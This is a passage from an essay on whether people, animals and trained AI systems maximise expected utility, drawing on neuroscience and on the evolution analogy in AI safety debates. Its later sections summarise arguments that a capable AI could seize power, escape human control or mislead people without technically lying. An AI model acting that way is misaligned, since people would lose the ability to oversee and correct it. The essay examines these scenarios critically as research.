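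The weights in prospect theory also depend on how people learn the odds. In 2004, Hertwig and colleagues compared people who read descriptions of gambles with people who pressed buttons to draw sample outcomes for as long as they liked before choosing. When the choice was between a certain 3 points and an 80% chance of 4, 36% of those who read the description took the gamble, against 88% of those who sampled. When it was between a certain 3 points and a 10% chance of 32, 48% of those who read the description gambled, against 20% of those who sampled. The samplers acted as though rare events mattered less than their probabilities warrant, whereas the 1992 weighting function gives rare events more weight than their probabilities warrant. This was partly because many samplers drew so few outcomes that they never saw the rare one. Even so, an observer who fitted a weighting function to one group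 would badly mispredict the other group's choices.

Most everyday risks are more like the sampling task than like a printed gamble. A driver, for example, isn't told the probability that the car ahead will brake. The violations of expected utility found with printed gambles refute the claim that people's choices always fit a single utility function over money and stated odds, but they can't show whether the brain computes something like an expected value when it has learned the odds from experience.

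## Recordings from brains

Neuroscientists have tested whether the brain computes anything like an expected utility mostly by recording the electrical impulses of single neurons in monkeys, rats and mice while the animals work for juice. If the mechanistic claim is true, these recordings should show a signal that combines the size, kind and probability of a reward on one scale, and the animal's choices should depend on that signal.

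### Dopamine and prediction errors

Dopamine is a chemical that certain neurons in the midbrain release across much of the rest of the brain. Schultz, Dayan and Montague (1997), in *A Neural Substrate of Prediction and Reward*, used an algorithm from reinforcement learning to explain recordings from these neurons in monkeys. The monkeys received a drop of juice for touching a lever when a small light came on. At first, most of the dopamine neurons fired a burst when the juice arrived. After several days of training, they fired when the light came on and no longer responded to the juice. If the monkey made a mistake and got no juice, the neurons fired well below their normal rate exactly when the juice would have come.

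The algorithm calculates an error at each moment t of a trial:

δ(t) = r(t) + γV̂(t+1) − V̂(t)

Here r(t) is the reward at that moment, V̂(t) is the current prediction of all the reward still to come in the trial, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Neuroscientists call δ the reward prediction error. The algorithm raises V̂(t) if δ is positive and lowers it if δ is negative.

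Suppose a drop of juice counts as 1 and γ is 1. Before training every prediction is 0, so the juice gives δ = 1 + 0 − 0 = 1. If each prediction changes by a tenth of the error, the prediction at the time of the juice rises to 0.1 after one trial, 0.19 after two and eventually almost 1. The predictions for earlier moments then rise too, until the prediction jumps from 0 to 1 as soon as the light comes on. After training, the light gives δ = 0 + 1 − 0 = 1, the juice gives 1 + 0 − 1 = 0, and a missing drop gives 0 + 0 − 1 = −1. The recordings have the same pattern, with a burst at the light, no change at the juice and a dip when the juice is missing.

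The algorithm also explains a result called blocking. If a rat has learned that a light predicts food, and the experimenter then plays a sound along with the light, the rat learns nothing about the sound, because the light already predicts the food and there is no prediction error to learn from.

If juice follows the light only half the time, V̂ settles around 0.5, a probability-weighted average that the animal has learned from experience. So according to the theory, the brain holds something like an expected value. Huijeong Jeong and colleagues disputed the theory in 2022, arguing that dopamine instead marks events whose causes are worth learning. In the theory's favour, *A hardwired neural circuit for temporal difference learning* (2025) offers evidence that the comparison between successive predictions is built into the brain's wiring. Even if the theory is right, r could stand for millilitres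 of juice or for something closer to utility.

### Utility in the dopamine signal

Stauffer, Lak and Schultz (2014), in *Dopamine Reward Prediction Error Responses Reflect Marginal Utility*, first measured how much utility two monkeys got from different amounts of juice. They offered an even chance of 0.1 or 1.2 ml against a sure amount, and varied the sure amount until the monkey took each option half the time. They set the utility of 0.1 ml at 0 and that of 1.2 ml at 1, so this sure amount, which was 0.76 ml on one day, had a utility of 0.5. An even gamble between 0.1 and 0.76 ml then gave the amount with a utility of 0.25, and further gambles gave more points on the curve. The resulting curves were steep in the middle and flatter at both ends, and they predicted well the sure amounts the monkeys would accept in place of 12 new gambles.

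Stauffer and colleagues then recorded 83 dopamine neurons while the monkeys received juice from three gambles without having to choose. Each gamble had two equally likely outcomes: 0.1 or 0.4 ml, 0.5 or 0.8 ml, and 0.9 or 1.2 ml. The larger amount was always 0.15 ml above the gamble's average, so if the neurons responded only to the difference in millilitres, all three larger amounts should have produced the same burst. But the burst for 0.8 ml was about twice as large as for the other two. The monkeys' utility curves were steepest there, so an extra 0.15 ml added the most utility. Economists call the utility added by a little more juice its marginal utility, and they usually treat it as part of an as-if description.

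The match was clear only when the better outcome came. When the worse outcome came, the dips in firing showed no significant relation to utility across the neurons as a group, perhaps because neurons that already fire slowly can't slow down much further. All the gambles in the recordings also had 50:50 odds. A monkey that distorts probabilities, as people do in prospect theory, would distort the odds of every gamble in the same way, so the experiment would not detect the distortion.

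Schultz's laboratory later tested the axioms with other probabilities. In *Nonhuman Primates Satisfy Utility Maximization in Compliance with the Continuity Axiom* (2021), Ferrari-Toniolo, Bujold and colleagues had four monkeys choose between a middling option and a gamble between a better and a worse one. As the probability of the better option rose, all four monkeys switched from rejecting the gamble to choosing it, and were indifferent at some probability in between, as the continuity axiom requires. A monkey that always chose the largest possible prize, whatever its probability, would have violated the axiom.

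Monkeys' choices satisfied the independence axiom less well. In *Risky choice*, Ferrari-Toniolo, Seak and Schultz (2022) gave three monkeys thousands of choices between gambles over 0, 0.25 and 0.5 ml, adapting both the Allais and the common-ratio problems. The monkeys seldom reversed a preference outright, but how often they chose the safer option often changed substantially between the paired problems. In the common-ratio tests, noise could explain part of this, as it could for people. In Allais's design, however, the difference in expected utility is the same in both problems, so a maximiser with constant noise should choose the safer option equally often in each. Cumulative prospect theory also fitted the choices better than expected utility did. In *Systematic comparison of risky choices in humans and monkeys*, Seak, Ferrari-Toniolo and colleagues (2023) tested 126 people and two monkeys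 and found that the two species chose comparably.

The utility curve that matched the dopamine signal therefore predicts a monkey's choices at 50:50 odds, but predicting choices at other odds also requires knowing how the monkey weights probabilities.

### Value neurons above the eyes

The prediction error is mainly a signal for learning. Researchers looking for signals that might drive the choice itself have concentrated on the orbitofrontal cortex, an area just above the eyes. In 2006 Camillo Padoa-Schioppa and John Assad recorded activity there while monkeys chose between different amounts of two juices. The Harvard Gazette's *Transitivity, the orbitofrontal cortex, and neuroeconomics* (2007) gives the example of a monkey that is indifferent between one unit of grape juice and three of apple, so a unit of grape is worth three of apple to it.

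*Orbitofrontal Cortex and the Computation of Subjective Value* (Padoa-Schioppa and Cai, 2011) describes three groups of neurons from that study. One group fired in proportion to the value of one of the juices on offer, another in proportion to the value of whichever juice the monkey chose, and the third according to which juice it chose, regardless of the amount. Their firing didn't depend on whether a juice was on the left or the right of the screen. In a later study, the cells for apple juice responded in the same way whether the alternative was grape juice or water. An animal that chooses by such values can't have cyclic preferences, because each option keeps the same value from one choice to the next. People with damage to the orbitofrontal cortex choose in cycles more often than other people.

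These cells adjust to the range of values on offer. Suppose a cell can fire up to 20 impulses a second. If the monkey is offered between 0 and 10 drops, each drop adds 2 impulses a second, and if the offers only go up to 5 drops, each drop comes to add 4.

Sébastien Ballesta and colleagues, including Padoa-Schioppa, used this adjustment to test whether the cells affect choices. *New insight into how brain neurons influence choices* (Bhandari, 2020) describes their two experiments. In the first, they made the cells for both juices fire faster by passing a weak current through the area while a monkey looked at two offers. For example, if the monkey likes both juices equally, 4 extra impulses in each group are equivalent to 2 extra drops of the juice with the 10-drop range but only 1 extra drop of the other. The monkeys' choices did shift towards the juice with the wider range. In the second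 experiment, the monkeys saw the offers one at a time. A stronger current during one offer disrupted the valuation, and the monkeys became more likely to choose the other juice.

Experiments on rodents have given conflicting results about whether economic choice depends on the orbitofrontal cortex. Gardner, Conroy and colleagues (2018), in *Medial orbitofrontal inactivation does not affect economic choice*, switched off the inner part of this area in rats. They had earlier switched off the outer part, and neither change affected how the rats chose between goods. The method worked, since it disrupted the same rats' behaviour in a different task. But Kuwabara, Kang and colleagues (2020), in *Neural mechanisms of economic choices in mice*, found that switching off the outer part made mice choose erratically. Gore, Hernandez and colleagues (2023), in *Orbitofrontal cortex control of striatum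 leads economic decision-making*, also found that rats needed the orbitofrontal cortex in their version of the task.

Zhou, Gardner and Schoenbaum (2021), in *Is the core function of orbitofrontal cortex to signal values or make predictions?*, point out that animals do not need the orbitofrontal cortex when they have directly experienced what each option is worth. They favour the view that this area represents the structure of a task, which an animal can use to predict several features of an outcome, including its value.

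### The case against a common scale

In *The case against economic values in the orbitofrontal cortex*, Hayden and Niv (2021) doubt that the brain normally uses values to choose. They define a value as a single number for an item's worth that can be compared across all kinds of goods and does not depend on the alternatives.

One objection is that experimenters estimate value from choices, so anything that affects choice will correlate with the estimated value. A juice that a monkey likes also attracts its attention and makes it move faster. Most orbitofrontal neurons show no relation to value, and among those that do, some fire more for better options and others fire less. If a cell responds to each of three options at an arbitrary rate, there is a one-in-three chance that its firing rate will rise or fall steadily with value. Such chance correlations are a serious problem for experiments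 with a handful of options, but less so for the juice experiments, which used many different amounts.

Another objection concerns a 1999 experiment in which Léon Tremblay and Schultz found that neurons responded weakly to a reward when the alternative was better and strongly to the same reward when the alternative was worse. Hayden and Niv interpret these responses as reflecting which option the animal prefers, and that preference can only exist after the comparison that values are supposed to make possible. Padoa-Schioppa and Cai had attributed the responses to the adjustment for range. If they are right, some later stage must undo the adjustment, or a monkey's preferences would change whenever the range did. Rustichini, Conen and colleagues found in *Optimal coding and neuronal adaptation in economic decisions* (2017) that changing the range did not change monkeys' preferences, so the brain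 seems to correct for the adjustment. This makes the common scale possible, but nobody can work out an option's value from the firing rate without knowing what else the animal has been getting.

Hayden and Niv propose a stricter test. If neurons represent amounts of value, their response to a new combination of two pictures that each promise 0.1 ml of juice should resemble their response to a different picture that promises 0.2 ml. They knew of no one who had tried this. They would also like to see a signal that stays the same when preferences change for reasons unrelated to what an item is worth. Experimenters can make people choose a snack more often by drawing attention to it, and activity in the orbitofrontal cortex changes with the preference. A defender could say that attention has made the snack more valuable, but then "value" is only another word for preference, and the theory has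 the same problem as one that redescribes the outcomes after every violation.

Their alternative is that animals learn directly what to do. In the actor-critic model from reinforcement learning, for example, a "critic" predicts how much reward will follow from the present situation, and its prediction errors strengthen or weaken an "actor's" tendency to take each action. Suppose four actions yield 1, 2, 3 and 3 drops of juice. The actor's tendencies may end up as 0, 0, 1 and 0. It then always takes one of the best actions, but its tendencies no longer show that the fourth action is just as good as the third or that the second is better than the first.

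Stefano Palminteri and colleagues reported behaviour in 2015 that fits this model. People learned which of two options won money more often, and separately which of two others lost money less often. When they later had to choose between the option that won less often and the one that lost less often, they tended to take the one that lost money, which had been the better choice in its original pair. Someone who had learned how much each option was worth would not do this, but someone who had learned values relative to the average in each pair would. The experiment therefore counts against the idea that people learn values on one fixed scale, but it doesn't prove that they learn without values.

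Brain imaging also provides evidence for a common scale. *Incomparability and Incommensurability in Choice* (2023), which questions the idea, mentions a study where activity near the orbitofrontal cortex tracked the rate at which people traded money for a look at attractive faces. Hayden and Niv's point about confounds applies to imaging too. The stimulation experiments are harder to explain this way. An electric current could bias a choice without involving values, but it is not obvious why a code for attention or for the preferred juice would make the bias depend on the ranges of the two juices. The evidence for a value signal that affects choice is therefore fairly good in monkeys choosing between juices, but it is much less certain whether the same signal covers money, effort, safety and company.

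### Many predictions at once

The 1997 theory has one prediction, V̂, for each moment. More recent work suggests that dopamine neurons carry many. In a distributional code, each neuron i has its own prediction Vᵢ and its own two learning rates:

Vᵢ increases by αᵢ⁺ × δᵢ if δᵢ is positive, and changes by αᵢ⁻ × δᵢ if δᵢ is negative.

Suppose a light is followed by 10 drops of juice half the time and by nothing the other half. A neuron that learns at the same rate from positive and negative errors settles at a prediction of 5, the average. A neuron whose rate for positive errors is three times its rate for negative errors settles at 7.5, where upward steps of 3 × 2.5 balance downward steps of 7.5. A neuron whose rate for negative errors is three times as high settles at 2.5. If the light is always followed by exactly 5 drops, all three neurons settle at 5. Together, the neurons can therefore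 distinguish a gamble from a sure reward with the same average.

Will Dabney and colleagues reported evidence for such a code in mice in 2020. *Asymmetric and adaptive reward coding via normalized reinforcement learning* summarises the findings. Neurons differed in how large a reward had to be for their response to switch from a dip to a burst, and in how strong their bursts were relative to their dips. These two properties were correlated, as the theory predicts, and the researchers could reconstruct the distribution of rewards from the neurons' activity. *Distributional reinforcement learning in prefrontal cortex* (2024) extends the result to single neurons in the prefrontal cortex of monkeys.

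An animal could use a distribution of rewards to calculate an expected utility, but it could equally well apply prospect theory or avoid any option with a bad worst case. An individual neuron's prediction doesn't follow the axioms. For example, in Kahneman and Tversky's common-ratio gambles, the prediction of the neuron whose rate for negative errors is three times as high as its rate for positive errors would be 3,000 for the sure 3,000 and about 2,286 for an 80% chance of 4,000. With both probabilities divided by four, it would be 300 for the chance of 3,000 and about 308 for the chance of 4,000. An animal that chose by this neuron alone would switch from the safer option to the riskier one, as most of their participants did.

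Dopamine neurons also differ in how far ahead their predictions reach. In 2025 Paul Masset and colleagues found that dopamine neurons in mice discount future rewards at different rates, and that those that discounted steeply in one task tended to do so in another. Also in 2025, Margarida Sousa and colleagues reported that the activity of dopamine neurons in mice contains information about how much reward is likely and when it will come. The differences may depend partly on brain region. According to *Dopamine transients follow a striatal gradient of reward time horizons* (2024), dopamine signals in rats reflect longer horizons in the lower part of the striatum, a structure deep in the brain, than in its upper outer part.

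Kurth-Nelson and Redish (2009), in *Temporal-Difference Reinforcement Learning with Distributed Representations*, had already worked out what could happen if such predictions jointly control behaviour. Suppose half of an animal's neurons multiply the value of a reward by 0.9 for each second of delay, the other half multiply it by 0.4, and the animal chooses using the average of the two values. Offered 3 drops now or 4 drops in one second, it values the first option at 3 and the second at 4 × 0.65 = 2.6, so it takes the 3 drops. If both options are five seconds further away, it values them at about 0.90 and 1.07, so it prefers to wait for the 4 drops. It will therefore plan to wait, then change its mind when the 3 drops become available. This never happens with a single discount rate, because adding the same delay to both options reduces their values in the same proportion. The animal has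 a utility function at every moment, but the one it acts on later conflicts with the one it used to plan. A real brain might combine its discount rates differently. If it used whichever rate suited the task, its utility function would depend on the task.

### From a signal to the whole animal

Schultz (2024), in *A dopamine mechanism for reward maximization*, describes the prediction error as the key component of a mechanism by which animals maximise their subjective reward. But such a mechanism can push behaviour towards higher reward without the animal ever maximising anything. In the actor-critic model, for example, the actor can follow habits from earlier training for a while after the rewards change, even if the prediction errors are perfectly accurate.

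Experimenters can check for this by changing what a reward is worth. They let a monkey eat as much as it wants of one food, then offer it a choice between that food and another. A healthy monkey switches to the other food. Padoa-Schioppa and Cai report that monkeys with damage to the central orbitofrontal cortex switch much less, although they still become full and have normal food preferences. The healthy monkey is evidently using an up-to-date value, not just repeating whatever was rewarded before. That supports the mechanistic claim for choices between foods. But the same monkey may act from habit elsewhere, and an animal with different habits and valuations need not be pursuing one quantity overall.

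Finding neurons that signal an option's value does not show that the value is an expected utility. An animal that followed prospect theory would also need neurons that signal the value of each option, and would also learn from prediction errors. The two theories differ in how the signal should change with the probability of a reward. If a monkey's brain computes expected utility, raising the chance of a juice reward from 0 to 10% should add as much to the signal as raising it from 45 to 55%, whereas under prospect theory the first change should add more. Recordings can distinguish the two theories if experimenters vary the probabilities as finely as they have varied the amount of juice.

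## What the human case says about trained systems

Natural selection and the training of neural networks have something in common. Each keeps the changes that do well by some measure and repeats this a great many times, and neither follows a plan for how the finished product should think. Writers on AI have therefore long treated human beings as a clue to what training will produce. As it bears on expected utility, the argument goes roughly like this:

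1. Natural selection favoured genes that raised inclusive fitness, which is roughly the number of copies of those genes that their carriers and the carriers' relatives passed on.
2. People don't aim at inclusive fitness. They use contraception, for example, and few men try to donate as much sperm as they can.
3. People don't aim at their brains' own reward signals either. Most would refuse an electrode that stimulated their reward circuits for the rest of their lives, which AI researchers call wireheading.
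4. People's choices don't fit one fixed utility function over outcomes, as Allais's problems showed.
5. People are highly capable all the same.
6. So optimisation can produce a highly capable system that neither pursues the objective that shaped it nor maximises expected utility.

Steps 2 and 3 concern inner alignment, while step 4 concerns consistency, which is a separate matter. A woman who wanted only to own as many stamps as possible, and planned her whole life perfectly around it, would have missed evolution's objective but would still be an expected-utility maximiser. An animal that wanted only descendants but had cyclic preferences would share evolution's objective without being a maximiser. People's use of contraception is therefore no evidence against the maximiser model, and the part of the conclusion about that model depends on step 4 alone.

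In 2022 the pseudonymous writer DragonGod asked on the forum LessWrong why people who worry about AI still used the expected-utility maximiser as their main example of a dangerous system. DragonGod didn't expect the systems that matter to be maximisers, and feared that readers who recognised a bad argument that AI is dangerous would dismiss the danger too.

In *Contra "Strong Coherence"* (2023), DragonGod argues that no known animal is strongly coherent and that deep learning probably won't produce a system that is. A strongly coherent system has terminal goals (things it wants for their own sake) that never change, and it at least approximately maximises expected utility over states of the world. Fear, play, friendship and love all helped our ancestors leave descendants, yet people and other mammals seem to value them for their own sake. DragonGod takes this as strong evidence that selection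 produces values that influence decisions in particular contexts, rather than fixed goals.

That inference is too quick, because someone can value friendship, play and safety for their own sakes and still trade them off at constant rates. A utility function with several terms would then describe her perfectly. Her values count against the maximiser model only if the rates shift in ways that the list of outcomes doesn't capture. The choice experiments found such shifts. For instance, people treated the same bank balance differently depending on how much they started with. But most of these experiments involved modest sums of money and a single sitting. The claim that people's goals change over the years rests on everyday observation, though few people would dispute it.

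DragonGod called the post low-confidence speculation and asked for better evidence. Researchers could find out which training environments select for coherence, whether systems become more coherent as they grow, and how game-playing networks such as AlphaStar, which plays *StarCraft II*, make decisions.

### Different conclusions from the same facts

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the co-founder and the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, use the human case to argue that AI is extremely dangerous. According to AI Frontiers' 2025 summary of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), they think that anyone who builds superhuman AI will by default lose control of it. They argue that evolution selected for fitness but produced humans who like ice cream and use condoms, and that training a system for helpfulness will similarly produce goals that nobody chose.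 Soares said on the podcast Clearer Thinking that such a system wouldn't need to hate people to kill them. If it didn't care about them and used the world's resources for its own ends, they would tend to die as a side effect.

This argument relies on the first two steps and doesn't require the system's goals to be tidy. But it does require a superintelligent system to pursue its eventual goals, whatever they are, with great persistence and skill, so the argument still depends on something close to a maximiser.

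Quintin Pope and Alex Turner, who both work on AI alignment, drew a more hopeful lesson from the same facts in 2022. Pope pointed out that if human values result from an inner alignment failure, then inner alignment failure is the only process known to have produced human values. He and Turner concluded that researchers should find out how it did so. Turner used diamonds as an example. Theorists had tried to design an ideal agent that would make as many diamonds as possible, but had trouble defining a diamond for an agent whose understanding of physics might change. Plenty of people care about diamonds, so some process in their brains must cause this, and researchers can study it.

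Critics answered that a process that produced human values once may not do so again in a machine. For example, people grow up among others of roughly equal power, and they are often much less kind to animals, which are weaker. Pope and Turner could reply that some people do come to care about animals, and that this must have an explanation too. Their proposal is a reasonable research programme, but it gives no assurance about systems developers build before anyone finds that explanation.

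Others think AI is dangerous but that the maximiser is the wrong picture of a dangerous AI. DragonGod, who holds this view, planned to work on preventing AI catastrophes. One person who answered the 2022 question agreed with most of it but asked where a system's abilities come from. Language models learned theirs by imitating people, so on this view they could match the best people in every field without pursuing outcomes of their own. It also holds that to get far beyond that level, a system would have to choose actions for their consequences, which is essentially what utility maximisation describes.

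A commenter on DragonGod's later post argued that even if agents with changeable values never turn themselves into maximisers, they might build one. DragonGod replied that nobody knows how to design a capable agent by hand, and that the search processes that produce capable agents don't produce maximisers. The commenter answered that someone could always put a capable mind inside a loop that proposes plans, scores them and picks the best. Such a loop might be inefficient, but nothing about human psychology rules it out.

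### Evolution or a lifetime of learning

Genes build a brain that then learns for decades, and they don't specify most of what people do. Pope (2023) argues in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* that this makes evolution a poor guide to AI training. The "sharp left turn" is a hypothetical point at which an AI system's abilities suddenly extend to many new fields while the methods that kept its behaviour safe stop working. People who expect it often cite how quickly humans overtook other species.

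Pope explains that speed with a rough calculation. If a brain updates itself twice a second, it makes about 1.2 billion updates in a 20-year generation, while natural selection takes a single step. For most of the history of life, nearly everything an animal learned was lost when it died. Once people could pass on even a ten-thousandth of what they learned, knowledge could build up about 100,000 times faster than evolution could add information to genes. AI developers have no comparable bottleneck to remove, because they already use most of their computing power for one long training run instead of for millions of short-lived learners.

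Pope makes a related point about inner alignment, where the usual worry is that a system will learn in one environment and then misbehave in another. A woman who uses contraception doesn't fit this pattern, because she learned her values in the modern world, from modern experiences. Comparing her with her ancestors on the savannah means comparing two systems that had different training, so it is no surprise that they behave differently. Pope argues that to repeat evolution's result, developers would have to create a second learner inside the first, give it a training signal that left out what they wanted, let it do about a billion times as much learning as the outer process, and never step in, which he thinks no sane developer would do.

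This is a strong objection to using contraception to predict how AI systems will behave after training. It doesn't affect step 4, since people's choices violate the axioms whichever process shaped them.

Steven Byrnes proposes a different comparison in *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI*, where AGI stands for artificial general intelligence:

| People | AI |
|---|---|
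| The genome | The code for training and running the network |
| Learning within a lifetime | Training |
| How an adult thinks and acts | What the trained network does |

The engineers who write the code then correspond to evolution. Byrnes expects people to keep designing learning algorithms, as they always have. He argues that automated search is good at finding complicated programs that take little compute to run, such as one that recognises trucks in photographs. Learning algorithms, by contrast, rest on a few general principles and can take weeks to run on a supercomputer. He still expects very difficult inner alignment problems with this analogy.

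If a lifetime of learning corresponds to training, the brain's reward signals correspond to the training objective, and the argument then depends on whether adults pursue those signals. Often they don't, although reward can still strongly shape their behaviour. Someone who takes a drug to suppress her appetite, for example, is deliberately weakening one of her own rewards. People's refusal of an electrode that would stimulate the brain's reward system is weaker evidence than it seems. A person who has never had such stimulation has never been rewarded for seeking it, so reward learning would not have made her want it. Many people who try addictive drugs do go on to seek them.

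Critics of Pope and Turner also doubted that the brain has one reward signal that a person could fail to maximise. Turner replied that the brain clearly has some built-in signals that strengthen some behaviours and weaken others, and that an adult's goals can differ from what these signals reward, whether there is one or many. That seems right, but without a single quantity to measure, nobody can say how far people have departed from their training objective. Engineers can at least write down a network's reward and compare it with what the network does.

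### Is fitness a goal at all?

Kaj Sotala disputes the first step in *Genetic fitness is a measure of selection strength, not the selection target*. He imagines breeding moths for a light colour. At the start, 60% of the colour genes in the stock are the light version and 40% are the dark. The breeder uses every moth with two light genes, three quarters of the moths with one of each, and half of those with two dark genes. If each moth that breeds passes on 100 gene copies, each original light gene leaves 45 copies on average and each dark gene leaves 32.5. These numbers are the genes' fitnesses, and they measure how strongly the breeder favours light moths. But the breeder is selecting for lightness, and it would be odd to say that he is selecting for fitness.

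In nature, the favoured traits also change. Factory soot gave dark peppered moths an advantage in English cities, and light moths regained it when the air became cleaner. Selection can even reduce a population's average fitness. A bush that evolves a trunk gains by shading its neighbours, but once all the bushes have become trees, they shade one another and put energy into wood that used to go into fruit.

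According to Sotala, people still largely pursue what evolution selected them to pursue. They want sex, and they want to have children and look after them. Long before modern contraception, foragers had smaller families than farmers, for whom children were an economic asset, and people limited the size of their families, sometimes by infanticide. Sotala therefore sees the human case as weak evidence that AI systems will keep pursuing what training selected for, especially if developers keep the selection criterion constant, which evolution did not do.

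*Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)* goes further and counts humanity as an evolutionary success, since human intelligence has enormously increased the number of copies of human genes. The essay argues that if intelligent species commonly strayed from fitness with disastrous results, we should find the ruins of earlier civilisations whose builders died out. But a species can achieve high fitness without aiming at it, and the second step is about aims. A character in the dialogue *The Standard Analogy* insists on this point, observing that fitness appears nowhere in human motivation.

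The two sides agree on most of the facts. People inherited drives that used to raise fitness, and they follow those drives even when doing so no longer raises it. People are fairly well aligned with evolution's objective if it was the drives, but not if it was the number of descendants. The objective is less open to dispute for a network trained by reward, because engineers have specified the score. But the tendencies that earned the network a high score in training, like human drives, can lead it away from the score in new situations. Sotala is right that a constant criterion should help, but developers commonly train a language model first on prediction and then on one or more kinds of reward, so its criterion isn't constant.

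Sotala's account of family size is useful for deciding whether people maximise expected utility, whichever side is right about fitness. He describes people as weighing several drives against one another, with results that depend on how they live. This is equally compatible with a utility function that includes the benefits and drawbacks of having children and with drives that no fixed function combines.

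### Do a trained system's motives have to be exactly right?

In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* (2025), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who was then about to join the AI company Anthropic, critiques Yudkowsky and Soares's book in detail. He accepts that trained systems may well have strange motives, but doubts that this leads to catastrophe as directly as the book suggests.

Carlsmith first argues that evolution couldn't have made people want inclusive fitness, because until recently nobody had the concept. Language models, by contrast, learn what "honesty" and "helpfulness" mean from human writing before developers train them to behave in those ways. A system can understand a concept without caring about it, but it is more likely to come to care about something it can represent. Carlsmith adds that good behaviour in current models has carried over fairly well to situations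 somewhat unlike their training. He complains that pessimists treat bad incidents as evidence that alignment is hard without treating the rarity of such incidents as evidence that it is easy.

He also examines the book's argument that a system with many different drives would try to take over the world. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that if a system has many preferences, at least one will probably be open-ended, so the system could always do a little better with more matter and energy. Carlsmith replies that a system can have some reason to seize power without having sufficient reason, since it might also dislike the methods it would have to use or the consequences of failing. The book's inference works if taking over has almost no downside for the system. That might be true of a superintelligence with many easy routes to power, but it is much less plausible for the systems that come before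 it.

Carlsmith thinks the book too often assumes that an AI's motives must be exactly right. An image classifier doesn't recognise cats as people do, and altered pictures that would fool no person can fool it, yet it may be reliable enough for ordinary use. Similarly, an AI might be guided by a concept he calls "schmonesty", which matches honesty throughout training but differs from it in some other cases. Whether that is dangerous depends on whether those cases arise and what the AI does in them.

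The kind of motive he hopes for departs from the maximiser model. An agent that refuses to lie checks whether each action is a lie. It isn't trying to minimise the number of lies in the world, or even the number of lies it tells, and it may refuse to lie today even though this will lead it to tell five lies later. We could give it a utility function that heavily penalises lying today, but tomorrow it would need a different one that penalises lying that day. Many people treat promises this way and manage their lives well.

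Carlsmith concedes that developers will also want systems that pursue long-term results, such as making money over several years, and that such a system will have an incentive to get around its own scruples. For example, a system that won't lie may look for a way to mislead people without lying. He is more optimistic than Yudkowsky and Soares, but he too is alarmed that people might have to rely on strangely motivated, smarter-than-human systems to turn down chances to seize power. His evidence from current models doesn't settle the matter, because a system that behaves well when it has no real chance of seizing power may not do so when it has one.

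### Stakes and reflection

A defender of the maximiser model could accept everything so far but argue that people are inconsistent mainly when the stakes are low. When the stakes are high and they have time to think, they notice contradictions and remove them. On this view, a more capable system would notice more contradictions, so it should end up closer to a maximiser.

The choice experiments give this reply limited support. Participants kept most of the choices that violated independence even after researchers pointed out the conflict. Allais's pattern also tends to appear when the prizes are large, though these prizes are usually hypothetical.

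One reply to *Contra "Strong Coherence"* suggests that agents will tend to resolve the contradictions they notice in matters they currently care about, but won't want to become maximisers in everything, because that would mean changing themselves in ways their present preferences oppose. For example, someone who finds that she is paying for two subscriptions to the same newspaper will cancel one, but she won't go on to work out an exchange rate between her savings and her friendships. DragonGod asked another commenter whether he would take a pill that turned him into an expected-utility maximiser, and specified in a footnote that the utility function would be simple. That condition makes the question too easy, since a person might refuse because a simple function would leave out most of what she loves, and still be happy to become more consistent.

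The same commenter regarded people as a halfway stage. Humans were the first species able to build an industrial civilisation, and they did it with brains adapted to an older way of life. On this view, the quickest route to a fully coherent agent is for people to build one, so their own incoherence is unsurprising. Human inconsistency neither refutes nor supports a prediction about systems far more capable than humans. If consistency rose steadily with intelligence, people should fit expected-utility theory much better than monkeys do, but in the small experiment by Seak and colleagues the two species fit it to a similar degree.

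### How much one case can show

Humans are a counterexample to the claim that every agent capable of science, trade and long-term planning must be an expected-utility maximiser. Because the claim covers all agents, one counterexample refutes it, whether or not evolution resembles gradient descent.

Predicting what the next capable system will be like is much harder. If we start by treating every proportion of non-maximisers among capable systems as equally likely, and then observe one system that isn't a maximiser, the probability that the next one isn't a maximiser rises from 1/2 to 2/3 by Laplace's rule of succession. Even this modest change assumes that both systems are random draws from the same population, and the differences between brains and neural networks make that doubtful.

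The billions of people alive today all inherited nearly the same brain design, so they don't count as billions of independent cases. But they provide a great deal of evidence about what that design learns in different surroundings, which is one reason a lifetime of learning is a more useful comparison than evolution. Other animals provide some evidence too, but they share much of our ancestry and none can do what people can.

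*The Evolution Argument Sucks* compares relying on evolution as evidence about AI to estimating the casualties of the war in Ukraine from the fact that most wars have fewer than a million, when almost any direct evidence about the war would count for more. The essay allows that in 2005 such a broad analogy may have been a reasonable part of a best guess about AI, but researchers can now observe trained systems directly. In *The Standard Analogy*, the character who defends the comparison replies that evolution is still the only example of an outer optimisation process producing a general intelligence, and that nobody understands what training builds inside a network.

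The first position is stronger for present-day networks. Researchers can give a language model the same gambles that they give people and look inside small networks for signs of planning, so they have little need to guess from human evolution. There is no direct evidence yet about systems much more capable than any person, and the human case is one of the few clues available. Anyone who predicts that such systems will be maximisers has to rely on theory, particularly arguments that inconsistent agents lose out to consistent ones.

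## Must a competent agent maximise expected utility?

The best-known theoretical reason for expecting capable AI systems to be maximisers is that inconsistent agents can give up things they want and get nothing in return. Omohundro claimed in *The Basic AI Drives*, and in a paper the year before, that an agent can rule out such losses only if its preferences fit a utility function. Yudkowsky's *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017) develops the idea with worked examples. The argument goes like this:

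1. An agent that breaks the axioms will accept some series of trades or bets that is certain to leave it worse off.
2. A sufficiently capable agent won't accept such losses.
3. So a sufficiently capable agent will obey the axioms and behave as if it maximises expected utility.

Yudkowsky thinks perfect consistency usually takes too much computation, so he expects only that a very advanced AI would look roughly like an expected utility maximiser to people who weren't clever enough to catch its mistakes.

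### Money pumps and Dutch books

In a version of Yudkowsky's example, someone prefers onion pizza to pineapple, pineapple to mushroom, and mushroom to onion, and will pay a cent to swap any slice for one she prefers. She starts with a mushroom slice, and a seller offers her pineapple for a cent, then onion for another cent, then mushroom for a third. She ends up with the slice she started with and three cents less, and a hundred rounds would cost her $3. Circular preferences can also be wasteful when nobody is exploiting them. In Omohundro's example, a person would rather be in Berkeley than San Francisco, in San Jose than Berkeley, and in San Francisco than San Jose, and so wastes a lot of time on taxi rides.

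She could protect herself by never paying for anything. Gustafsson (2022) answers in *Money-Pump Arguments* that if she really prefers one slice to another, she must be willing to pay some amount, perhaps tiny, to get the slice she prefers.

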